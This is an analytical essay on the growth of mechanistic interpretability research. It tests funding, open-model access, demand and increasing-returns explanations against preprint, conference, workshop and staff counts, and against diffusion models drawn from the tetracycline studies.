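# Testing explanations for the growth of interpretability research with timing and comparison evidence

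## The growth of interpretability and four explanations for it

Mechanistic interpretability, or interpretability for short, is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations. A neural network is a program that does simple arithmetic with a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are set automatically during training. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that researchers can see every parameter and every intermediate value but do not know what any of it means. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the task of finding out into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. If a test fails, researchers have to change either the hypothesis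 or the way they divided the network.

One well-known finding helps explain how language models, the networks that predict how a text continues, can predict B after the sequence ABABA. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, use this case to illustrate the induction head, a mechanism that researchers described in 2022. A language model contains attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier in the text. At the last A, some heads search for a previous A, and others attend to whatever came right after it, which was B. The same mechanism works for other repeated sequences, so it explains a general ability. But Saphra and Wiegreffe note that it leaves out how the model recognises that the sequence repeats, and how it gets from attending to B to predicting B.

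Researchers can test claims of this kind because they can run a network, unlike a brain, twice under identical conditions with a single change. In Nanda's example, a researcher wants to know where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. The researcher asks which sport Babe Ruth played, but gives one part of the network the values it would have had if the question had been about Jordan. If the answer changes, that part holds the knowledge. The experiment requires full access to the model's internals, so the supply of models that give outsiders this access is a possible cause of the field's growth.

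### From the Circuits posts to the present

Chris Olah coined the field's name to distinguish the work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. The name first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts by OpenAI researchers between March 2020 and April 2021. Researchers from the thread then moved to the AI company Anthropic, and in 2021 the work shifted from image models to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that researchers posted most results on blogs, forums and chat servers until mid-2023. Many newcomers came from outside machine learning, often because they thought understanding AI systems could make those systems less dangerous. A training programme called MATS became a main point of entry.

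Researchers had meanwhile found that single neurons were poor units of explanation, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In October 2023 a paper on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* offered an alternative. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to re-express the first network's activity as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. This method extracted a large number of interpretable features from a very small language model. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven follow-ups from the next year or so. "Tens of millions of dollars" then came into the field, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. An older community of language-processing researchers, who had published similar analyses since 2016, began to use the new name for their own work.

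Disappointment followed in 2024 and 2025, when features that had looked crisp turned out to be vague. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering and turned to narrower problems directly relevant to safety. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change by Anthropic's team in December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Work toward the older goal continues. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire estimated that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons (Hindustan Times, *AI models may not be so opaque after all*). Over the whole period the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds, and from a few dozen papers a year to several hundred.

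### Four explanations

Increasing returns means that output per researcher or per dollar rises as the field grows. Shared tools could have this effect. Nanda pointed out that researchers can train an expensive sparse autoencoder once and then use it cheaply many times, so the cost per project falls as more people use it. Shared concepts also save effort. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah revisited a mathematical framework from 2021 using the language of features, which its writers did not have. A larger field also has more mentors, and newcomers with mentors become productive sooner. One result can also reduce the work needed for later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* started from a method that Anthropic had already developed.

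These examples show how research could become easier as the field grows, but not whether it did. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later judged that it had progressed much more slowly than it could have. A popular tool can lead many researchers to take the same slow approach. Nanda's most recent group of trainees was notably more productive than earlier groups, and he guessed that language models had become good enough to speed up their work. If he is right, a small field would have benefited as readily as a large one, so the gain is not an increasing return, although it would look the same on a graph of papers per researcher.

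According to the funding explanation, the field grew because there was more money for researchers and computing. Grants pay people to write interpretability papers when they would otherwise have done other work. Charities from the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, have given millions of dollars in such grants. But if the account in Astral Codex Ten is right, much of the money arrived after the results of 2023, so the field's success may have attracted funding as much as it resulted from it.

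According to the access explanation, the field grew because models and tools from outside it became available. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect, provide this access. A student can swap values inside a downloaded model, but not inside one that only answers questions over the internet. The work is often low-cost because interpretability rarely requires training a language model. Tools that interpretability researchers build and share count as increasing returns instead of access. For example, when the research group EleutherAI released sparse autoencoders for every layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, the model counted as access and the autoencoders as a shared tool.

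The demand explanation is that language models made more people want the field's results or want to work in it. Some of this demand would come from employers. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to investigate misbehaviour by its models, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire over an acquisition or partnership. Some would also come from researchers' career choices, since many moved into language research from other areas as models such as GPT-3 drew attention.

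### Increasing returns and self-reinforcing entry

A field can also grow through self-reinforcing entry, in which the people already in it draw in new people. This does not require increasing returns. In an invented example, a field starts with ten researchers, each of whom brings in one newcomer a year. In the constant-returns column, every researcher writes two papers a year. In the last column, each doubling of the field raises papers per researcher by a fifth, from 2 to 2.4 after the first doubling.

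| Year | Researchers | Papers, constant returns | Papers, increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 48 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 115 |
| 4 | 80 | 160 | 276 |

Output grows eightfold in three years even with constant returns, so fast growth is not evidence of increasing returns. The relevant quantity is the ratio of papers to people. *Scale-free identity* (2024) describes a measure by Bettencourt and colleagues that captures it, in which new papers grow in proportion to new authors raised to a power α, the scaling exponent. An α of 1 means constant returns, and anything higher means increasing returns. In the table, α is 1 for the constant-returns column and about 1.26 for the other, since 2 to the power 1.26 is roughly 2.4. The higher value is a generous assumption, because *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) found only marginal increasing returns in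 physics, mathematics and economics.

Even on the generous assumption, the number of researchers alone accounts for 160 of the 276 papers in year four. Increasing returns raise each researcher's output, but something else (money, open models, demand or the recruits themselves) has to bring researchers into the field.

Self-reinforcing entry is easy to confuse with increasing returns. Nanda takes on about eight trainees every six months, which is self-reinforcing entry because it recruits people into the field. It becomes an increasing return only if trainees go on to produce more because the field has more mentors than it used to. In the comments under *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on how donors choose causes, the writer draws the same distinction for social movements. A recruit who persuades others to join is a multiplier, whereas increasing returns would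 require each further recruit to cost less as the movement grows.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about the record.

| Explanation | What growth should follow in time | Who the new authors should be | Which other fields should grow too | What should happen when the cause goes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | The field's own size, tools and results, with papers per researcher rising | Trainees of established researchers and users of the field's tools, more productive than earlier newcomers | Only those that can use the same tools and concepts | Tools and written results remain, so papers per researcher fall slowly, or faster if mentors leave |
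| Funding | Grants and new posts, after the time it takes to hire and publish | Grant holders, trainees on stipends, staff of grant-supported organisations | Other fields with the same funders | New authors become fewer once existing grants run out |
| Access | Releases of open-weight models and of outside tools | Academics, students and independent researchers who have no models of their own | Other research that needs a model's parameters | Outsiders stay with older models or leave; work inside AI companies continues |
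| Demand | Jumps in the prominence of language models, and incidents that call for an explanation | People from neighbouring fields, students choosing a topic, company staff | Most research on language models, including work that needs no parameters | Newcomers choose other topics, and some existing work drops the label |

The last column is the most informative in principle but the hardest to observe, because causes seldom disappear cleanly. Self-reinforcing entry makes it even harder to interpret. If a grant programme brings in fifty people and they bring in others, growth can continue for a while after the money stops. Relabelling, in which existing work takes on the field's name, makes the column on new authors less reliable. A language-processing researcher who adopts the word "mechanistic" looks like a new entrant but may have changed nothing else.

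The four explanations can all be partly true, and all four causes can contribute to a single paper. For example, a student on a grant may choose the topic because language models are in the news, then download an open-weight model and study it with a sparse autoencoder that someone else trained. The useful question is how much of the growth would have happened without each cause.

### Why the answer matters

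The forum writer saulius (2020) argued in *A cause can be too neglected* that very new causes have set-up costs because they have no existing knowledge to build on, no mentors, and few outsiders who care. These costs reduce the value of the first dollar, which donors and researchers who think about young fields often assume does the most good because of diminishing returns. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, guessed that in most areas the first $10,000 is spent on setting priorities, organising, or measures that later turn out to be suboptimal. The philosopher William MacAskill has described the pattern as an S-curve, in which returns rise while people work out where they can contribute, then diminish.

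If returns increase, an early grant or hire is worth more than its direct output. In year three of the invented field's increasing-returns column, a 41st researcher would add about 3.6 papers a year, roughly 2.9 of their own and 0.7 by raising everyone else's output. With constant returns, the same person would add two papers and leave the others' productivity unchanged. An early hire may recruit others in either case, but those recruits would give up other work to join, so part of that gain is a transfer.

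If outside causes produced interpretability's growth, the case for early investment does not carry over to other young fields. A funder who made similar grants elsewhere because interpretability grew quickly after a few early ones would be counting on free models and a surge of public interest that the next field may never get.

Theory does not establish which of these situations to expect. Economists have reason to expect competing firms to expand until returns stop rising, but *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that donors are less strategic than firms, so a research field could stay small even while its returns were rising. The answer may also have changed over time. By 2025 Nanda thought interpretability probably drew too many people relative to other kinds of AI safety research, partly because its teaching materials were better. If returns followed an S-curve,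 they could have been increasing in 2021 and diminishing by 2025, and an average over the whole period would hide both trends.

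## How much the field has grown, by different counts

Whether returns increased depends on the ratio of papers to people, and neither is easy to count because no register lists interpretability papers or researchers. The available figures come from keyword searches, conference papers sorted by a language model, submissions to the field's own workshop, and a list of staff at research organisations. All show growth, but over the same length of time some show a doubling and others a fivefold to eightfold increase.

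### Preprints

The longest series counts arXiv papers whose titles or abstracts contain "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders", "probing" or close variants. arXiv is a server where researchers post papers, usually before peer review.

| Year | Papers | Ratio to previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | – |
| 2021 | 69 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 81 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 125 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 257 | 2.1 |
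| 2025 | 657 | 2.6 |

Output rose nineteenfold in five years, an average of 81% a year. Growth almost stopped in 2022 and then sped up every year. More than half of the papers in the series date from 2025.

The totals depend heavily on the search terms. An earlier version of the query also included the word "interpretability" on its own, which matched papers from almost every part of machine learning. Dropping that word cut the count severalfold, but the count still rose steeply over time.

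The narrower query has a different weakness, because its terms fit some years better than others. Sparse autoencoders became a standard tool of the field only after October 2023, so the query catches recent papers that use them, even those without the word "mechanistic". A 2020 paper about individual neurons might contain none of the terms. Sparse autoencoders and probing also predate the field, so some early matches may have little to do with it.

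Errors of this kind matter most at the start of the series, where the numbers are small. If the true figure for 2020 were 20 papers, growth to 2025 would be 33-fold, and if it were 50, growth would be 13-fold. An error of 50 papers in the 2024 figure would still leave growth from 2024 to 2025 between 2.1-fold and 3.2-fold. The recent acceleration is therefore much better established than the nineteenfold growth since 2020.

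The count also omits blog posts unless their authors later turned them into preprints. Since most results before mid-2023 appeared as posts, it understates early output. Some of the later rise must come from people who were already doing this kind of work and began writing it up as papers.

### Papers at the main conferences

Conference papers have passed peer review, and the total number accepted is known, so interpretability's share can be calculated. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 80,814 main-track papers from five large AI conferences (ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) between 2017 and 2025. Their software took candidate phrases from each paper's title and, where available, the authors' keywords. It ranked the phrases by how close their meaning was to the whole document's, then merged variants of the same phrase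 into one label.

The label "mechanistic interpretability" covered 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The conferences also grew, from 12,121 accepted papers in 2023 to 19,800 in 2025, but that explains only a small part of the rise. The label's share of accepted papers rose 4.7-fold, from about 0.11% to 0.51%.

This count is strict, because a paper on sparse autoencoders gets the label only if the software picks out the phrase itself. Requiring an exact label can lower a count considerably. In the same dataset, some 3,720 papers from 2025 had a keyword containing "language model", but only about 1,296 had the single label "large language models". Khanbayov and Kurban also left out workshop papers and the secondary "findings" track, where new topics often appear first. Their interpretability series appears in a list of topics chosen mainly for rapid growth in 2025, so its last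 ratio may somewhat overstate the field's growth.

Another way to count is to have a language model read the papers. For a dataset of 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, a model called DeepSeek V4 Flash read every title and abstract and decided whether the paper was about AI safety. It then put each safety paper into one of 17 subdomains. Interpretability was the largest, with 657 papers out of 2,328. (The match with the arXiv figure for 2025 is a coincidence, since one number covers a single year of preprints and the other eight years of accepted papers.)

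The 657 is a total for the whole period, but the yearly numbers of safety papers imply that at least 596 of the interpretability papers, or about 90%, date from 2023 or later. The conferences accepted only 9 safety papers in 2019 and 105 from 2020 to 2022. At most 52 of those 105 can have been about interpretability, because adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, was a larger subdomain in those three years. Even if all 9 papers from 2019 were about interpretability, that makes at most 61 interpretability papers from 2019 to 2022.

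The model's category is also much wider than the keyword label. If interpretability had made up 28% of safety papers in 2025, its average share over the period, it would have had about 210 papers that year. That is twice as many as Khanbayov and Kurban found, even though it covers three conferences and their count covers five. The actual share varied from year to year, so 210 is only a rough estimate.

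Reading abstracts avoids dependence on a single phrase, but it requires a judgement about what counts as safety research. The classifier put work on explainable AI, an older area concerned with justifying a model's outputs to its users, in a separate class outside safety. The boundary is unclear, so two papers with the same method could be classified differently because only one abstract mentions misaligned AI. Each safety paper also received only one subdomain, so a study that looks inside a model for signs of deception might count under deception rather than interpretability. The figures for 2026 are incomplete because NeurIPS takes place in December.

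### Submissions to the field's own workshop

The number of accepted papers depends on what reviewers and conference organisers accept as well as on what researchers produce, so submissions track production more closely. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has taken place three times. It received 143 submissions in July 2024, 320 in December 2025 and 801 in July 2026, according to its programme chairs (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026, *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*).

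The unequal intervals between the workshops hide a sharp acceleration in submissions. They rose 2.2-fold over the first 17 months, or about 1.8-fold a year, and then 2.5-fold in the next seven months, or almost fivefold a year. Three data points from two host conferences are weak evidence, and a workshop attracts more submissions as it becomes better known, even if the amount of research stays the same. But this is the only count with a separate interpretability figure for 2026, and it shows no sign of a slowdown.

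The December 2025 workshop also drew more than 600 attendees, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the next edition, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. Many people who attend a workshop at a large conference are curious visitors, so the figure measures interest in the field more than its size.

### Staff

Counts of people are much weaker evidence than counts of papers. A September 2025 list of technical AI safety organisations gives each one's founding year, research category and estimated number of full-time staff. Ten are categorised as "interpretability".

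| Organisation | Founded | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| David Bau's research group | 2022 | 12 |
| Max Tegmark's research group | 2022 | 5 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |

The total is 122 people, and Anthropic accounts for a third of them, so a wrong guess about that one company would noticeably change the estimate for the whole field. Assigning each organisation to a single category causes further errors. Google DeepMind is listed under miscellaneous safety research, so Nanda's interpretability team there adds nothing to the total, while all 40 people listed for Anthropic are counted.

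Adding up staff by their organisation's founding year gives 40 in 2021, 57 in 2022, 65 in 2023 and 122 from 2024. The list has only one staff figure for each organisation, so these totals don't show how many people worked in the field each year. For example, they count 40 interpretability researchers at Anthropic from the day it opened. This exaggerates the early size of the field and so understates growth at organisations that hired steadily.

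One reader of the list, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, pointed out that it measures employment at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It omits university researchers who do similar work under another name, and many Chinese groups. The researcher also put the center's technical staff at about 18, while the list had 10. Another reader thought that dozens of organisations were missing. The estimates came from web searches and the organisations' websites, and Apart Research appears twice with different numbers of staff.

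Because of these gaps, dividing papers by staff is misleading. Between 2022 and 2025, arXiv papers rose 8.1-fold and listed staff 2.1-fold, so papers per listed employee rose from 1.4 to 5.4. This is not strong evidence of increasing returns, because the papers come from everyone who posts on arXiv, while the staff come from ten organisations. In the conference dataset, only about a quarter of safety papers had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder. If most new authors are students and academics whom the list omits, the ratio would rise even if nobody became more productive.

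### Relabelling

A paper can enter these counts because its authors changed their vocabulary. Saphra and Wiegreffe, in their history of the word "mechanistic", distinguish four uses of it. The narrow technical sense covers work that makes a causal claim about how a model produces its output, and the broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to the community that grew up around the Circuits posts and AI safety, or to interpretability research as a whole. The older language-processing community came to accept this last meaning, partly because the term had become popular.

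That community was large enough to affect the totals. At ACL and EMNLP, the leading language-processing conferences, the number of papers on interpretability and model analysis rose from about 90 in 2020 to about 160 in 2023, or about 21% a year. The arXiv search returned fewer papers, 125, for all of 2023. The growth at these conferences also shows that interest in the subject was rising outside the group that coined the new name.

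A rough calculation shows how much of the growth relabelling by this group could explain. Suppose its output kept growing by 21% a year, reaching about 235 papers in 2025, and that none of its papers matched the arXiv search in 2023 but all of them did in 2025. Subtracting them leaves about 420 papers in 2025, still 3.4 times the 2023 total. The second assumption is extreme, because the search already included "probing", one of the older community's own terms. If a researcher replaced "probing" with "mechanistic interpretability", their papers would have been counted both before and after the change. The calculation leaves out researchers in computer vision and explainable AI, who could also have adopted the name.

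The conference keywords are more exposed to relabeling, because a paper can enter the count just by changing its label. But the older, broader label "interpretability" also grew, reaching a peak of 4.4 times its 2022 level between 2023 and 2025, and Khanbayov and Kurban found no comparable topic in decline. This is evidence against a pure swap of names, which should have made the older label stall as the new one took off. The evidence is not decisive, because a single paper can carry both labels.

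The language model's classification is the least sensitive to the word "mechanistic", because it depends on what an abstract describes. It can still be affected by another kind of relabelling, in which authors present familiar interpretability work as a contribution to AI safety.

### AI-assisted writing

Language models have made papers easier to produce, which can raise every publication count without any change in the field. Some of the extra papers are real research done faster, while others only add to the count. In 2026 the workshop's chairs, who are specialists, read hundreds of abstracts and often could not work out what a paper was claiming.

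Arditi and colleagues ran every submission through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, and recorded how much of each paper it flagged. Flagged text became more common from one edition to the next. Pangram analyzes only style, so its results don't show whether a model ran the experiments or only corrected the English of someone writing in a second language.

The authorship figures are more useful for estimating the effect on growth. Single-author papers made up about 9% of submissions in 2024 and 24% in 2026, and they contained more flagged text than average. Their number rose from about 13 to about 190, which accounts for roughly 27% of the total increase. Without them, submissions still grew 4.7-fold, compared with 5.6-fold with them.

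The share of papers whose first author had led at least one other submission to the same edition rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author of six. Without these papers and the single-author papers, the number of submissions still grew at least 3.5-fold, however much the two groups overlap. This shows that the increase did not come mainly from lone authors submitting in bulk, but it doesn't limit how much AI could have contributed, because teams use the same tools.

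Screening and peer review filter out part of the excess. The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review for incomprehensible abstracts or invented references. Acceptance rates were much lower for papers that read as heavily AI-generated, and Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the text as AI-generated in more than 90% of spotlight papers. Counts of accepted papers should therefore be less inflated than counts of submissions or preprints.

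The filter may be getting weaker, though. Pangram flagged 17% of the 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated, whereas almost every 2024 review read as human-written. For 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had received both human and AI-generated reviews, recommendation scores averaged 1.38 points higher in the AI-generated reviews.

Paper counts have also risen outside interpretability. A comment on the analysis by Arditi and colleagues reports that single-author papers at the journal TMLR increased 13-fold in one year. The journal has since introduced quotas that limit someone who writes only single-author papers to two submissions a year.

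Timing limits how much of the earlier growth AI tools could have caused. The arXiv count rose from 34 to 81 by 2022, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year. Arditi and colleagues describe the chat assistants of 2023 and 2024 as perhaps useful for discussing ideas or polishing a draft. Coding agents that can run experiments came later. AI tools therefore probably inflated the counts only slightly up to 2024, more in the 2025 preprints and most in the 2026 submissions. The counts also rise fastest in 2025 and 2026, so some of the apparent acceleration probably comes from papers becoming easier to write. Arditi and colleagues think AI tools probably played a significant part in the recent growth but do not try to estimate how much.

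### What the counts agree on

Four of the measures can be compared over a period of two years.

| Count | Period | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv keyword search | 2023–2025 | 125 | 657 | 5.3-fold |
| Conference keywords | 2023–2025 | 13 | 100 | 7.7-fold |
| Workshop submissions | July 2024–July 2026 | 143 | 801 | 5.6-fold |
| Staff at listed organisations | 2023–2025 | 65 | 122 | 1.9-fold |

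The three publication counts grew five- to eightfold in two years. Each has a different main weakness, and correcting for it reduces the growth but does not eliminate it. Growth falls to 4.7-fold for the conference count when measured as a share of all accepted papers, to 3.5-fold or more for the workshop count when single-author papers and repeat first authors are excluded, and to 3.4-fold for the arXiv count under the extreme assumption about relabelling. A threefold increase in two years is a reasonable minimum, although growth could be lower if several distortions affect the same count.

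The counts also show that most of the research is recent and that growth has been accelerating. The arXiv and conference keyword series both rose faster in 2025 than in 2024, and workshop submissions rose faster still in 2026. An explanation that covers only the early years, when a small group was writing the Circuits posts, would therefore not account for most of the papers.

The growth before 2023 is much less certain. The doubling in 2021 and the near-standstill in 2022 appear in only one series, and the counts for those two years differ by 12 papers. The number of researchers is even less certain. The staff list shows that new organisations appeared, mostly in 2024, but not how many researchers produced the papers in any year.

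## Why a growth curve cannot identify its own cause

Interpretability research has grown roughly exponentially, with some acceleration since 2023. Self-reinforcing growth can produce this curve, but so can outside causes, as three simple models show.

### Three models of growth

Let N be the number of researchers in a field and t the time in years. In model A, each member brings in r new members a year:

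dN/dt = rN

The solution is N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting size and e is about 2.718, so the field grows exponentially through self-reinforcing entry alone.

In model B, nobody recruits anybody, and the size of the field follows an outside quantity M:

N = kM(t)

M could be a research budget, in which case k is the number of researchers each dollar supports. M could also be the supply of open-weight models or public interest in AI, so model B covers the funding, access and demand explanations. If M grows exponentially at rate r, model B produces exactly the same growth curve as model A.

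Model C adds increasing returns. Researchers get more done as the field grows, and their better results attract more newcomers per member:

dN/dt = rN^(1+ε)

Here ε is a small positive number. The growth rate is now rN^ε, which rises with the size of the field. If ε is 0.1, each doubling of the field raises its growth rate by about 7%.

Only model C has to grow faster than exponentially, but this is hard to detect. Suppose all three fields start with 100 researchers and a growth rate of 0.4, or about 49% a year. After three years there are 332 researchers in A and B and 359 in C. That 8% difference is much smaller than the errors in the counts of interpretability papers.

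After five years the difference is 26%, which careful counting might detect. But M does not have to grow at a constant rate. Model B can reproduce any curve, including model C's, if the budget equals N(t)/k. The recent acceleration in interpretability papers could therefore reflect increasing returns or a budget that grew faster each year.

Most fields probably grow through a mixture of recruitment and outside causes, and the growth curve does not determine the proportions. Suppose members recruit at rate r while outside causes add a flow of people that grows at 0.4 a year. If that flow starts at (0.4 − r) × N₀, the whole field grows at exactly 0.4 whatever r is. Members bring in a quarter of the newcomers if r is 0.1 and three quarters if r is 0.3, but the two curves are identical. It is just as hard to separate the effects of different outside causes. If money and public interest both grow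 by 49% a year, any division of the effect between them fits the curve equally well.

### What a temporary shock can reveal

Now suppose that a one-year grant adds 20 researchers to each field.

| Years since grant began | A and B without grant | A with grant | B with grant | C without grant | C with grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| 1 | 149 | 179 | 149 | 150 | 182 |
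| 2 | 223 | 267 | 223 | 230 | 281 |
| 3 | 332 | 398 | 332 | 359 | 442 |
| 5 | 739 | 887 | 739 | 931 | 1,170 |

In model B the 20 researchers leave when the money stops, and the field returns to its old path. In model A they stay and recruit others, so the field remains 20% larger than it would have been. In model C the gap widens to 26% after five years, because a larger field also grows faster. Even if all 20 left model A's field when the grant ended, the ten or so people who joined because of them would keep it about 7% larger.

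The size of the lasting effect also shows how much recruitment there is. After three years, the 20 extra researchers would become 36 in a mixed field where members bring in half of the newcomers, and 66 in model A. The two fields have identical growth curves without the grant, so we can only distinguish them by how they respond to it.

A shock is much less useful for telling A from C. Three years after the grant began, the field is 20% larger in A than it would have been without it, and 23% larger in C. No existing count could detect that difference. The ratio of papers to people is a better test for telling A from C.

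Even testing the contrast with B requires a large shock or detailed records. Yearly growth in interpretability preprints has ranged from 1.2-fold to 2.6-fold, so nobody could predict a year's total well enough to notice an extra 20%. A grant of this size would provide useful evidence only if someone tracked the 20 researchers and the people they brought in.

A return to the old path does not rule out recruitment either, because real researchers eventually leave. Sornette, Deschâtres and colleagues describe a similar process in book sales in *Endogenous Versus Exogenous Shocks in Complex Networks*. In their model, each buyer leads an average of n other people to buy. If n is below 1, one purchase leads to an average of n/(1−n) further purchases before the effect dies out, which is one purchase when n is 0.5 and nine when n is 0.9. Similarly, if 20 grant holders and everyone recruited after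 them each brought in an average of 0.9 others, about 180 more people would eventually enter the field, but it would still shrink back as people left.

Sornette and colleagues tested their model on Amazon sales ranks. One health book jumped from a rank in the 2,000s to sixth place in less than 12 hours, just after a New York Times article recommended it. A novel with no such article rose slowly to its peak and fell slowly afterwards, over about four months. Across 138 peaks, sales fell faster after sudden jumps than after slow climbs, as the model predicted. The decline after a jump was still slow enough to suggest that most sales came from chains of readers and few directly from the news. The researchers chose these 138 peaks from about 1,000 because their declines fitted a simple mathematical form. The method therefore works on clean cases, which a research field may not provide.

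Economists have applied similar reasoning to cities, which might be large because of a good location or because their size attracts more people. Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, treated the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War as a temporary shock to the relative sizes of its cities. They found that even large shocks had little effect on city size in the long run. They concluded that location determines which regions are dense, while increasing returns affect how large the differences in density become.

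Recovery can have other causes, though. The destroyed centre of Hiroshima regained its population density within five years, although it had no special natural or transport advantages. People seem to have returned partly because they expected others to return. If a field lost its grants, researchers might stay because they expected others to stay, so a quick recovery would not show that outside conditions determine the field's size. A lasting increase is ambiguous too, because people who have spent a year learning a subject may stay to avoid starting again elsewhere.

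### The tetracycline dispute

Sociologists have argued for decades about whether doctors adopted the antibiotic tetracycline because their colleagues had. This process, called contagion, is the equivalent of self-reinforcing entry. Tetracycline went on sale in November 1953, and the classic study of its spread is *Medical Innovation* (1966) by James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel.

*Social Contagion and Innovation* (Burt, 1987) describes how Coleman and colleagues studied the drug's spread among 125 doctors in the Illinois cities of Peoria, Bloomington, Quincy and Galesburg. They used pharmacy records rather than doctors' memories to date each doctor's first prescription, searching three days of records in roughly every month. After 17 of these sampling periods, 109 of the doctors had prescribed the drug. The researchers also asked doctors whom they turned to for advice and with whom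 they discussed cases. Doctors connected in these ways tended to start prescribing at about the same time. Coleman and colleagues concluded that conversations between doctors had spread the drug, especially just after its release and among the best-connected doctors.

Burt looked for contagion in the shape of tetracycline's adoption curve. Let y be the share of doctors who have adopted the drug and k a constant for how readily doctors adopt it. If doctors decide independently, dy/dt = k(1−y), so adoption is fastest at the start and slows as fewer doctors remain. With contagion, dy/dt = ky(1−y). Adoption then starts slowly because there are few colleagues to copy, speeds up, and slows near the end, which gives an S-shaped curve. The actual curve had no slow start, so Burt concluded that contagion was not the main cause. He did find signs of contagion between doctors with similar positions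 in the network, who might have seen each other as rivals.

*Modeling diffusion of multiple innovations via multilevel diffusion curves*, which analyses bribery in pop radio, still uses this rule, treating an S-curve as the sign of spread from within and a steadily slowing curve as the sign of outside influence. But an S-curve can also arise without contagion. If a product's price falls steadily and the most that buyers will pay clusters around a middle value, sales start slowly, speed up and slow down again, even if no buyer knows another. Contagion can also occur without a clear S-curve, as a later study of another drug found. The predictions of a contagion model also depend heavily on how many people adopt at the start. In one of Burt's contagion curves, 16% of doctors adopt by the end if one doctor starts, but 70% do if ten start.

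Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, looked at what else had changed during those months. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every US doctor in the first year, and its sales representatives visited doctors in person. In the original study, 57% of doctors said sales representatives had first interested them in the drug, and only 7% said colleagues had. Colleagues mattered more later, when 28% of doctors named them as their last source of information before adopting, more than any other source.

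Van den Bulte and Lilien estimated the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed tetracycline would do so in a given month, using four measures of how many of the doctor's relevant colleagues had already adopted it. Without advertising data, all four measures showed contagion. The odds of adoption were two to three times as high for a doctor with the maximum exposure to adopters as for one with none. They then added the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, giving older advertisements less weight. Lederle's advertising predicted adoption, but none of the four contagion effects remained statistically significant, and two became negative.

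The effect disappeared because the two possible causes had risen together. By the time a doctor had many colleagues who prescribed tetracycline, the doctor had also seen months of advertisements for it. Van den Bulte and Lilien illustrate the problem with an example from the sociologist Max Weber. When a shower begins, people in the street put up their umbrellas at the same time, but they are responding to the rain, not to each other.

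But this result does not show that advertising spread the drug. The advertising figures varied by month but not by doctor, so controlling for anything else that rose over the same months could have removed the contagion effect too. Van den Bulte and Lilien also accept that their method could have missed subtle forms of contagion.

A later reanalysis of the same data reached a different conclusion. It used a multilevel model that gave each city a separate baseline adoption rate for each month. The baseline accounts for whatever all the doctors in a city had in common that month, including advertising and the share of local doctors who already used the drug. The test then depends mainly on whether doctors with more adopters among their contacts adopted sooner than other doctors in the same city that month. The reanalysis found that social networks did contribute to adoption and that the earlier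 advertising result was misleading. Van den Bulte and Lilien had found no significant association between exposure and adoption within any given month. With so few doctors, the answer depends on how the analyst separates shared conditions from personal contacts.

More detailed data gave a clearer result for another drug. Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, studied 185 doctors in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York during the 17 months after the launch of a treatment for a chronic viral infection. Their data included the number of sales calls each doctor received each month. They also gave each month its own baseline, which removed any influence that affected all the doctors equally.

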